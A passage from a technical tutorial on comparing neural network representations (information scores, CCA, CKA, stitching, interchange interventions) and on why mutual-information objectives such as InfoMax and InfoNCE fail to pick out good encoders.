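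Networks trained on the first bit seemed able to discard more of the input, but the comparisons between networks were too messy to interpret. The team took the results as evidence against their theory, and perhaps as stronger evidence that they had chosen a poor experiment. They had set details, such as how low the loss had to be to count as zero, more or less at random. Averaging over layers also means that a network can score below 1 when compared with itself. If its first layer has all 5 bits and its second has only the 1-bit answer, the four pairs of layers score 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, which average 0.6.

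A bigger experiment would not have fixed the main problem, which is what a score of 1 means. The joint entropy has three parts:

H(T₁,T₂) = H(T₁|T₂) + I(T₁;T₂) + H(T₂|T₁).

The score is 1 exactly when both conditional entropies are zero, so each representation determines the other through an invertible map between the values that occur. That map may scramble the values completely, although the team took a score of 1 to mean that two layers represent the same state of a computation. Networks A and B from the four-input example score 1, but a threshold of 0.5 recovers the label perfectly from A and no better than chance from B.

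If both encoders are injective, each representation determines the input X, and the score is H(X)/H(X) = 1 whatever the networks have learned. Transformers almost surely map different prompts to different representations, so a trained language model and a randomly initialized one would score 1 on the same prompts. With continuous inputs, both entropies are usually infinite and the ratio is undefined. Comparing representations only up to a tolerance, or grouping them into bins, can bring the score below 1, but the score then depends on the size of the tolerance or bins.

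### Measures with narrower invariances

Four common measures ignore fewer maps. All of them usually start by subtracting each neuron's mean.

- Linear regression predicts the neurons of one layer from weighted sums of the neurons in the other, and reports R², the share of variance explained.
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this with new sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers often average the correlations.
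- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) records how similar each pair of examples is within each layer, then compares the two sets of similarities.
- Procrustes distance rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.

Almudévar and Ortega list what several of these measures ignore. The table's entry for CCA follows Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues. Their paper, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, notes that CCA-based measures are invariant to any invertible linear map. Rotations here include reflections and swaps of neurons.

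| Measure | Changes it ignores | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-information score | any invertible map of either layer | 1 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map of either layer | 0.02 |
| Linear regression, R² | any invertible linear map of the predicting layer; rotations and overall rescaling of the predicted layer | 0.0004 |
| CKA, linear version | rotations and overall rescaling of either layer | 0.0004 |
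| Procrustes distance, squared | rotations of either layer | 0.98, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible |

The four narrower measures all treat A and B as almost unrelated, because no linear map turns A's order into B's.

Kornblith and colleagues argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that even linear maps can be too permissive when there are few examples. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, the examples' activation vectors are usually linearly independent. When they are, an invertible matrix can map them to any other linearly independent set of the same size, so a measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps must give every such layer the same score. For example, with 512 neurons and 500 images, a linear regression has 512 weights to satisfy 500 equations, so it can fit any targets exactly, even random numbers.

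Kornblith and colleagues concluded that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations and overall rescaling. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Kornblith's group reasoned that the relative sizes of activations matter for the task and that rotating the activations does not affect how gradient descent proceeds. Another remedy is to fit the linear map on some images and test it on others, since a map that has merely fitted random numbers will fail on the new ones.

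It may also make sense to ignore all invertible linear maps in the layer just before the output, because the head's weights can compensate for them exactly. Nielsen and colleagues start from the principle that a similarity measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave the output probabilities unchanged. By that principle, CKA is too strict for this layer, because scaling up one neuron's activations and scaling down its outgoing weights to match can lower the CKA score without changing any output.

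### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network's head can use another network's representation. A researcher freezes both networks and trains a map, called a stitcher, that converts T₁ into input for the head that normally receives T₂. If the head performs about as well as it does with T₂, then T₁ contains the information the head needs, in a form the stitcher can convert for the head.

Almudévar and Ortega show that the loss caused by stitching is a form of conditional usable information. Let L₂ be the head's loss on its own representation and Lₛ the lowest loss it reaches on T₁ through any allowed stitcher. An observer who has only T₁ must accept Lₛ. An observer who has both can use whichever route has the lower loss. The gain from also having T₂ is therefore

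I_V(T₂ → Y | T₁) = max(0, Lₛ − L₂).

If the head's loss is 0.30 bits on its own representation and 0.45 bits after stitching, T₂ has 0.15 bits of usable information about the label beyond what T₁ provides. Training a stitcher to minimize the ordinary cross-entropy loss therefore estimates this quantity directly. Almudévar and Ortega divide the accuracy after stitching by the head's original accuracy to get a score that is easier to read.

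A stitcher that works in one direction does not show that two representations are equivalent. A network's own weights stitch each layer perfectly into the next, but if the later layer has merged inputs that the earlier one kept apart, no stitcher can separate them again. Almudévar and Ortega therefore train stitchers in both directions and report the lower score.

Even when neither network has lost any information, a restricted stitcher can also work in only one direction. Suppose A keeps its threshold of 0.5, B has the head that labels values between 0.15 and 0.85 as 1, and a stitcher may only rescale and shift. Subtracting 0.1 from A's outputs lets B's head classify all four inputs correctly. In the other direction, A's head can get only three of the four right, because B's two label-1 values lie between its label-0 values. The accuracy ratios are 1 from A to B and 0.75 from B to A. With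 unrestricted stitchers, both would be 1.

Almudévar and Ortega also claim that, with an optimal head and unrestricted stitchers, the head's loss can stay the same after stitching if and only if I(Y;T₂|T₁) = 0, meaning that T₂ adds no information about the label beyond what T₁ provides. The "if" direction is sound. If T₂ adds nothing, a stitcher could take each value of T₁, draw a value of T₂ at random from those that occur with it, and give the head inputs that are as informative about the label as its usual ones.

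The other half has counterexamples. Let the label be a fair coin toss, and let T₁ and T₂ be copies of it, each wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors. Swapping one copy for the other leaves the head's loss unchanged, so stitching succeeds in both directions. Yet someone who has T₁ would gain 0.21 bits about the label from T₂, because the copies' errors are independent. The usable-information formula gives zero because its observer can use either copy but cannot combine them. Equal loss after stitching therefore does not show that two networks succeed and fail on the same inputs. Comparing the answers directly would show that these two copies disagree on 18% of inputs.

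Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers with 14 architectures. They allowed three kinds of stitcher: rotations, rotations with overall rescaling, and all affine maps (any linear map plus a shift). The difference in accuracy ratio between the two directions was most often near zero, but many pairs had large differences, which a study that stitches in only one direction would miss.

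### Similar representations and similar functions

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a label Y if neither adds information about Y to the other, and representationally similar if neither adds information about the input X. For deterministic encoders and unrestricted readers, representational similarity means that each representation determines the other, which is the condition for a shared-information score of 1.

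Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every label that is a function of the input. If T₁ determines T₂, anything about such a label that can be worked out from T₂ can also be worked out from T₁. By the same reasoning, functional similarity for a label implies functional similarity for any coarser version of it. For example, two representations that are functionally similar for a dog's breed are also functionally similar for whether the dog is a terrier.

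The reverse fails because networks can discard different details. For the two cats and two dogs in the photograph example, in that order, one encoder outputs 0, 1, 2, 2, which gives both dogs the same output. Another outputs 0, 0, 1, 2, which gives both cats the same output. Either encoder's output determines whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog, so the two are functionally similar for that label. But each encoder keeps a detail that the other discards, and their shared-information score is 1 bit out of 2, or 0.5.

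With a limited set of maps, the implication still holds if a map in the set reproduces T₂ exactly from T₁, because the head then receives its usual input. A very good approximation may not be enough. Suppose T₂ has two independent neurons, one with variance 99 that is irrelevant to the label and one with variance 1 that determines the label. If T₁ contains only the irrelevant neuron, it explains 99% of the variance in T₂, but the head's predictions from it are no better than chance.

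Such cases seem to have been rare in the experiments. Almudévar and Ortega counted an accuracy ratio above 0.95 as high functional similarity and measured representational similarity by R². For all three kinds of stitcher, the proportion of pairs with high functional similarity approached 1 as R² approached 1. Many pairs with low R² also had high functional similarity, as expected of networks that discard different details.

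They tested coarser labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small images whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. They kept the same encoders and changed only the heads. Functional similarity was higher for the 20 groups than for the 100 classes, apart from rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training the stitchers. Part of the increase may come from higher chance accuracy, since random guessing is right 5% of the time with 20 equally common groups and 1% with 100 classes.

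R² was always highest with affine maps and lowest with rotations alone. This had to happen if the fitting worked, because each set of maps contains the narrower ones. Almudévar and Ortega also compared standard similarity measures with the R² from rotations and rescaling, across pairs of layers in fully connected networks. The squared correlation was 0.937 for CKA and 0.912 for representational similarity analysis, which compares how two layers rank the distances between examples. It was 0.650 for a version of CCA that first discards the weaker directions in each layer. For networks of this type, CKA is therefore a reasonable substitute for training a stitcher limited to rotations and rescaling. Almudévar and Ortega did not test transformers or stitch fully connected networks to convolutional ones.

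### Close outputs from dissimilar representations

Two networks can give almost identical probabilities for every label and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove this for networks that compute

p(y|x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) ),

where f(x) is the representation just before the output and g(y) is a vector for label y. Many image classifiers and language models have this form.

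If the probabilities match exactly, the representations must be linearly related. Choose a reference label y₀. The formula gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) ).

Two networks with the same probabilities agree on the left-hand side for every x and y. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) span the whole space, we can solve these equations for f(x), which equals a matrix times the other network's representation. The matrix is invertible if the other network's differences also span the space. This is an identifiability result, meaning the outputs determine the representation up to a known set of changes.

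Nielsen and colleagues show that this conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are only close. In two dimensions, the label vectors can be arranged like the spokes of a wheel, with each input's representation near the spoke of its own label. A second network has the same spokes in a different order, and its representations have moved with them. Both networks give every input the same most likely label, but they differ in the second most likely. Lengthening all the spokes gives the most likely label nearly all the probability, so this difference hardly affects the KL divergence. The representations stay where they were, and no linear map turns one order of spokes into the other.

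| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence between the outputs | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so labels to which both networks give low probability barely affect it. But the equations for f(x) use the log-probabilities of unlikely labels just as much as those of likely ones. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity measure cannot usefully exceed 1, so with two dimensions the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25. For the networks in the table, the distance stays near 1.32.

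The construction proves that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To look for them, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about networks with nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Representing ten classes in only two dimensions may also make such rearrangements unusually likely.

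On a simpler synthetic task, wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations, so the differences between retrained networks may shrink as networks grow. However, these representations also had only two dimensions.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interpretability researchers also compare networks with algorithms. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm first computes whether the first pair matches and stores the answer as a variable. To test whether the network does this, a researcher runs it on two inputs and copies the part of the hidden state thought to contain the variable from one run into the other. The network's output should then match the algorithm's output after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for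 which the two outputs match.

The variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an invertible alignment map that converts the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. Most of them use linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when any invertible map is allowed. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

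- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- every layer is injective;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to assign one to each variable and leave at least one spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

In the proof, countably many inputs and swaps can produce only countably many hidden states. But a layer's activations can take uncountably many values, and uncountably many of those lead to any given output. The alignment map can therefore send each swapped state to an unused point from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. Injectivity ensures the hidden state still contains enough information to determine that answer. The map acts as an enormous lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

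The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. For the task with four items, they used a small three-layer network. Linear maps matched two of the algorithms much less well at the third layer, which might suggest that the variables are no longer present there. Non-linear maps matched them almost perfectly at every layer. A network with random weights reached more than 80% with the most complex map. Another algorithm, which stores a copy of the first item, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, because the item did seem to be present in the hidden states.

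In their other task, the model must name the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learn the task. A non-linear map still matched the algorithm to randomly initialized models of every size with 100% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they don't solve the task, so the only evidence for this result is experimental.

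The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The match depends on the map:

| Alignment map | Match during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | nearly perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

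The alignment map trains on the algorithm's answers, so a powerful map can learn to solve the task itself. In a further test, the match was poor when the sentences used people's names that the map had not seen in training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some matches that come from memorization.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they suggest examining the trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, though they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Probes raise the same question of how much computation to allow when reading information from a network, but a successful swap can look more convincing than a successful probe because it changes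 the network's output.

### A procedure for comparing networks

Suppose a company replaces a large model with a smaller one and wants to know whether the two work the same way. It could compare them as follows.

1. **State what "same" means.** If the claim is that the models give the same answers, compare the answers input by input. If it is that one model's head could use the other's representation, use stitching. A claim about how the activations are arranged calls for CKA or Procrustes distance, and a claim about a shared algorithm calls for swaps of hidden states.
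2. **Choose the allowed maps before seeing any scores.** For stitching, the choice should reflect what someone could actually put between the two networks. Fit the maps on one set of examples and test them on another, with many more examples than neurons. As with probes, report results for several kinds of map if none is the obvious choice.
3. **Test both directions.** Report both scores. If the small model's representation can replace the large one's but not the other way round, the small model may have kept details that the large one discards, or the allowed maps may be too simple to convert the large model's representation.
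4. **Repeat the comparison with an untrained network.** It should have the same architecture as one of the trained networks and use the same maps and examples. If stitching the small trained model into the large one gives an accuracy ratio of 0.95 and an untrained copy gives 0.93, the stitcher is doing nearly all the work. If the untrained copy gives 0.30, training accounts for most of the score.

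## Train by maximising mutual information

Ties in mutual information are more serious in training than in comparisons of finished networks, where one can switch to another measure. The InfoMax objective maximises I(X;T), which is the same for every invertible encoder, so it gives gradient descent no basis for choosing between them. Researchers have still trained very useful encoders with methods derived from InfoMax, and much of that success seems to come from parts of the methods that exact mutual information does not measure.

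### Every invertible encoder ties

On the four inputs with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, networks A and B both reach the maximum I(X;T) of 2 bits. InfoMax therefore scores them equally, even though a single threshold can recover the label only from A.

Choosing between encoders with equal mutual information requires something else. Tschannen and colleagues point out that Linsker already discussed constraints in his original 1988 paper. If T can take only two values, it can hold at most 1 bit. InfoMax then rules out any encoder that sends three inputs to one value and the fourth to the other, because its information is only 0.81 bits. But there are three ways to split four inputs evenly, each with 1 bit, and only one matches the labels.

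With continuous inputs, I(X;T) may be infinite for every invertible encoder. In 1995 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski suggested maximising the entropy of the representation instead. Differential entropy can change under an invertible transformation, so it can rank invertible encoders. For one neuron with outputs between 0 and 1, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. A continuous invertible encoder reaches it only by replacing each input with its percentile, counted from the bottom or from the top. With several neurons, the uniform distribution over the cube of possible outputs has the highest entropy, and under it the neurons are independent.

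### Independent outputs need not be the true factors

Independence looks like a promising way to choose between solutions with equal mutual information. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover hidden sources, such as separate voices, from recordings that mix them, by looking for statistically independent outputs. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, ICA recovers the sources except for their order and scale.

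InfoMax fails to recover the sources when the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are then always infinitely many solutions. One construction uses percentiles. Let X₁ and X₂ be a person's height and weight. Let T₁ be the person's height percentile and T₂ their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. T₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the height, so it is independent of T₁. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair of independent outputs. Both encoders are invertible and fill the unit square evenly, so neither InfoMax nor entropy can distinguish them.

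*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes Hyvarinen and Pajunen's method as a generalization of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, which makes vectors perpendicular one at a time. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that the percentile construction gives independent outputs even if the sources were dependent. So independent outputs are no evidence that an encoder has found the sources.

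Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, here meaning that each factor behind the data, such as an object's size or position, has its own coordinate in the representation. They start with independent factors and scramble them in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
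2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones. With two uniform factors and a 45-degree rotation, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82). Raising only the second factor to 0.9 changes both new coordinates, giving (0.50, 0.97). Each suitable rotation scrambles the factors differently, so the family is infinite.

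The same images could have been generated from size and position, or from the scrambled factors by a generator that unscrambles them first. An encoder that is disentangled for one set of factors is entangled for the other, and training on images alone cannot determine which set is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even unlimited data would not help. Every step of the scrambling is invertible and preserves independence, so InfoMax with an added reward for independence would still give infinitely many encoders the same score.

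The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a suitable network can exploit. They also trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven image datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

Knowing how examples relate to each other can change the answer. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the problem "seriously unidentifiable" for independent samples without temporal or similar structure. This does not rule out methods that use such structure, for example which frames of a video are neighbors. The two-view version of InfoMax uses information of this kind, namely which views came from the same image.

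### The contrastive bound

Two-view methods cannot compute the mutual information between their two representations exactly, so most maximise a lower bound on it. The usual bound is InfoNCE (information noise-contrastive estimation), which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Take a batch of K images, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the representations of the two views of image i. A critic is a function f(a,b) that scores how well two representations match. InfoNCE is the average over the batch of

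log [ e^f(aᵢ,bᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(aᵢ,bⱼ) ) ].

For each aᵢ, the critic has to pick the true partner bᵢ out of K candidates, and the K − 1 wrong candidates are the negatives. InfoNCE equals log K minus the critic's cross-entropy loss on this task. That loss is never negative, so the estimate can never exceed log K. With a batch of 128, the ceiling is about 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, even if the two views share 50 bits (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits). With the same batch, a critic that always gives the true partner a probability of ½ yields an estimate of 6 bits, and one that gives all candidates equal probability yields zero.

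Critics range from simple to flexible. A bilinear critic computes aᵀWb, where W is a trained matrix. A separable critic passes a and b through two small networks and takes the inner product of the results. The most flexible kind feeds both vectors into one network. If the critic could be any function, it could undo any invertible maps we applied to a and b, so the best achievable score would stay the same. A bilinear critic can undo only linear maps. It is limited in the same way as the probes that define usable information, and this makes the objective favour some invertible encoders over others.

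The bound also requires the examples within each batch to be independent. Tschannen and colleagues showed that it can fail without this, using two normally distributed variables that consist of a part shared by the whole batch and a part that varies within it. The true mutual information is about 0.02 nats, but it is 0.83 nats once the shared part is fixed. The InfoNCE estimate from such batches exceeded the true value, so it was no longer a lower bound. Practitioners often break the independence condition on purpose. Van den Oord and colleagues, for instance, learned better speech representations when the negatives came from the same speaker as the true pair.

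### Accuracy improves while the information stays constant

Tschannen and colleagues tested whether mutual information explains the success of these methods. They used the top and bottom halves of MNIST's handwritten digits, 392 pixels each, as the two views. After training the encoders without labels, they froze the top-half encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict the digit from its output. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw top-half pixels scores about 85%, and small networks trained on the labels score about 94%.

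In the first experiment, both encoders were invertible whatever their weights. They used RealNVP, an architecture in which each layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a change to the others, so every layer is easy to reverse. The mutual information between the encoded halves therefore always equals that between the original halves, which is finite because neither half determines the other. If the objective had been exact mutual information, its gradient would have been zero everywhere.

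Yet training with a bilinear critic raised the estimate and also raised the classifier's accuracy above the pixel baseline. The same happened with InfoNCE and with a second lower bound, NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. Since the true information was constant, the rising lower bound must have been getting closer to it. The encoder was rearranging the information into a form the critic could use better. The classifier probably benefited too because a bilinear critic, like a linear classifier, works on weighted sums of activations.

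In the second experiment, Tschannen and colleagues trained the same kind of invertible encoder to make its representation less useful to a linear classifier. The classifier learned to name the digit, while the encoder learned to make the classifier assign equal probability to all ten digits. The encoder started close to the identity map, so a linear classifier on its output was at first about as accurate as one on raw pixels. After training, a new linear classifier trained on the representation did worse than one trained on the pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum.

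They add a thought experiment that needs no training, in which the encoder is a lossless compression program, such as the one that produces PNG files. It loses no information, so it is a perfect InfoMax encoder. But a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels, because a small change to the image can alter many bits of the file.

In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used a network that could be invertible or not, and started it near the identity. They added the same faint random noise to both halves, so the views shared that information. An encoder that maximised true mutual information would have kept the noise. Training instead produced encoders that were increasingly hard to invert and that greatly weakened parts of the input, while the estimated mutual information and the accuracy both rose. This does not prove that the true information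 fell, because a map can be hard to invert in practice and still be invertible in theory. But it suggests that maximising the bounds tends to produce encoders quite different from the ones that preserve information most faithfully.

### Better bounds, worse representations

If mutual information were responsible for the good representations, a tighter bound should give better ones. Tschannen and colleagues compared the three kinds of critic with identical encoders. The most flexible critic gave the highest NWJ estimate, and so the tightest bound, but its representations barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the lowest NWJ estimate and the best accuracy. The comparison of tightness uses the NWJ estimates because all three critics came close to the InfoNCE ceiling.

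A flexible critic can untangle a complicated representation by itself, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to produce a simple one. These methods keep the encoder and discard the critic after training, so they lose whatever untangling the critic did.

The encoder's architecture also matters. Tschannen and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network of similar size to reach the same estimate of mutual information, either 2 or 4 nats, instead of maximising it. The convolutional encoder's representations were clearly better for classification, although the two architectures score about the same when trained on labels. The experiment matched only lower bounds on the mutual information, so the true values could have differed.

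Tschannen and colleagues repeated the critic and architecture experiments on CIFAR-10, where the pixel baseline is about 24%, and found the same patterns. Both datasets contain small images, and a linear classifier is only one way to read a representation. They mention that other researchers found only marginal gains with nonlinear classifiers. The invertible-encoder results don't depend on the scale of the experiment, however, because an invertible encoder keeps the true mutual information constant.

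Aitchison and Ganev (2021), in *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder*, go further and argue that mutual information is a poor motivation for InfoNCE. As used in practice, InfoNCE is a loose bound on mutual information even with unlimited samples, and they point out that InfoNCE works even though maximising mutual information itself does not. They instead treat InfoNCE as fitting a probabilistic model of the data, with an objective equal to the model's log evidence up to a constant.

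### How the critic and the views choose an encoder

Tschannen and colleagues offer an explanation from metric learning, which trains encoders to put similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. If both views share an encoder and the critic is a plain inner product, InfoNCE equals an existing metric-learning loss, up to a constant and a change of sign. Such a simple critic is a weakness when estimating mutual information, but in metric learning it defines what "close" means.

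*Inference via Interpolation* (2024) splits InfoNCE into two terms, following work by Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. The alignment term rewards similar representations for the two views of an image. The uniformity term rewards spread-out representations and amounts to an estimate of their entropy. Applying an invertible map to the representations can change both the distances between them and their differential entropy.

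For example, suppose the critic is f(a,b) = −10(a − b)² and the batch is very large. The table gives the InfoNCE scores of networks A and B under three rules about which inputs count as views of the same thing. In the second and third rows, an input's partner is equally likely to be the input itself or the other member of its pair.

| Partner of each input | True information between views | Score for A | Score for B |
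|---|---|---|---|
| The same input | 2 bits | 1.05 bits | 1.05 bits |
| Inputs 1 and 3 paired, 2 and 4 paired | 1 bit | 0.98 bits | −2.55 bits |
| Inputs 1 and 2 paired, 3 and 4 paired | 1 bit | −2.55 bits | 0.98 bits |

A and B output the same four numbers, so they are equally spread out and differ only in the alignment term, not the uniformity term. The second row pairs inputs with the same label, which A places 0.1 apart and B places 0.6 or 0.8 apart, so it favors A. The third row pairs inputs with different labels and favors B. In the first row, the critic gets no information about which inputs belong together, and the networks tie again. A critic that could be any function would give both networks 1 bit in the last two rows, so the views break the tie only when the critic depends on distance.

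### The information constraint in the views

A defender of mutual information can reply that the choice of views also limits the information their encodings can share. By the data processing inequality, the encoded views cannot share more information than the views do. If we randomly recolor each view, the color of one no longer predicts the color of the other, so an encoder gains nothing by keeping color. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a similar principle, InfoMin, which Yonglong Tian and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under InfoMin, good views share as little information as possible beyond what the task needs.

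The reply has merit even without any geometry. For the encoder with only two possible values, ordinary InfoMax scored the three even splits of the four inputs equally. When each input is paired with a partner that shares its label, the split by label gives 1 bit of mutual information between the views, and the other two even splits give zero. Exact mutual information then selects the right encoder, up to swapping the names of the two values.

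It does so because the encoder has no room for anything else. If there is room to keep all four inputs distinct, A and B both reach 1 bit and tie again. The views determine which information an encoder must keep, but an encoder with spare capacity may also keep the rest, in any arrangement. Tschannen and colleagues held the views fixed in their experiments with invertible encoders, so the information in the views cannot explain why some of those encoders were better than others.

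Choosing views also requires knowing what the task will be. Recoloring images is harmless for recognizing handwritten digits but could leave an encoder unable to tell similar birds apart. Zaliaduonis and colleagues point out more generally that a factor that is a nuisance in one task may be essential to another.

Their own theorem gives conditions under which contrastive training recovers the geometry of the hidden factors. They assume that each image comes from a point z drawn uniformly from a sphere, and that a second view comes from a nearby point z̃ with probability density proportional to e^(κ z·z̃), where κ sets how tightly the views cluster. The encoder's outputs also lie on a sphere, and the critic is an inner product. With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the distribution implied by the encoder's inner products. An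 encoder that minimises it makes the two distributions match, so it must preserve the inner products between hidden points and therefore recovers the sphere up to a rotation or reflection.

This avoids the impossibility results because training uses pairs and the critic ties probability to distance. It also depends on what Zaliaduonis and colleagues call the diversity condition, which requires that views starting from almost any point have some chance of reaching every region where data occur. Ordinary image augmentation is likely to violate this condition, because cropping and recoloring a photograph of a cat will never produce a photograph of a dog.

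When the condition fails, Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that an encoder that distorts the geometry can have a strictly lower loss than any that preserves it. They propose a corrected loss under which the right geometry can be optimal, but not uniquely so. The geometry the encoder learns then depends more on the network's architecture. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since the architecture mattered more when the views were less diverse.

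### Objectives that state their geometry

If geometry does much of the work, a training objective can include it openly. In 2020 Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues proposed maximal coding rate reduction, which asks how many bits it takes to store the activations to a chosen precision. For a layer of d neurons, the coding rate is

R = ½ log₂ det( I + (d/ε²) C ),

where I here is the identity matrix, C is the average of t tᵀ over the examples' activation vectors t, and ε² is the squared error we are willing to accept. The objective is the rate for all the examples together minus the average rate within each class. It rewards a representation that spreads out as a whole while each class stays compact.

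Suppose a two-neuron version of A places the label-0 inputs very near (1, 0) and the label-1 inputs very near (0, 1), and let ε² be 0.1. The rate for all four inputs is about 3.46 bits and the rate within each class is about 2.20 bits, so the reduction is 1.26 bits. A two-neuron version of B places one input of each class near each point. Each class is as spread out as the whole set, so the reduction is about zero. Both encoders keep all four inputs distinct, so I(Y;T) is 1 bit for both.

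The reduction of 1.26 bits is more than the label's entropy, so it is not an estimate of I(Y;T). The formula treats the activations as normally distributed, and ε sets a scale, much as added noise does when researchers measure information in a layer. Rotating the activations leaves the result unchanged, but doubling them raises it from 1.26 to 2.19 bits. Training therefore has to fix the size of the activations, and anyone reporting a coding rate should state ε and the normalization.

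Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) base their textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, on compression and information gain of this kind. They interpret the layers of common networks as steps of an algorithm that improves the coding rate, and extend the approach to training without labels. They also present it as a justification for contrastive learning.

Another family of methods directly trains activations to be normally distributed. *Inference via Interpolation* argues that this might be a natural target. If the critic uses squared distance, the uniformity term pushes up the entropy of the representation. Among all distributions with a given average squared length, the isotropic normal distribution, which has the same spread in every direction, has the highest entropy.

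*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) derives the same target from the information bottleneck objective. On this account, an ideal representation of an input is its list of probabilities for the K possible labels. When the labels are unknown, Domb assumes the least informative distribution over such lists, the flat Dirichlet, which treats them all as equally likely. Dividing K independent exponential variables by their sum gives this distribution, and each exponential variable can be the sum of two squared standard normal variables. So 2K independent normal variables can represent the K probabilities. Each pair of normal variables also has an angle that doesn't affect the prediction, which adds an overhead of log 2π, or about 1.84 nats, per label.

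Domb uses this chain to justify SIGReg, a penalty that pushes an encoder's outputs toward an isotropic normal distribution by checking their one-dimensional projections. SIGReg comes from LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder by predicting the representation of one view from another.

Invertible distortions of a representation do not change the bottleneck objective, so the objective cannot favour normal distributions. Domb therefore goes too far in calling the preference for them "a direct consequence" of the bottleneck principle. The preference comes from two choices about geometry, which may both be sensible. One is to assume maximum entropy, which depends on the coordinates in which we measure entropy, and the other is to relax the Dirichlet distribution to a normal one.

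A normal target also fails to distinguish between many encoders. Rotating an isotropic normal distribution leaves it unchanged, as do many nonlinear maps that rearrange the points without changing their density. An encoder could meet the SIGReg target perfectly and still place images of the same object far apart. LeJEPA's other term, which rewards predicting one view from another, has to rule out such encoders.

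## Train by compressing the representation

The information bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − β I(Y;T), rewards an encoder for discarding information that does not help to predict the label, whereas InfoMax rewards it for keeping information. In a deterministic network, the exact bottleneck objective is usually either infinite or unaffected by small changes to the weights, and it is the same for every invertible recoding of T. Researchers who train deep networks with "the bottleneck" therefore minimise a substitute, and their results depend on which one they use. Even if they could minimise the exact objective, they would have problems on most classification datasets.

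### When the input determines the label

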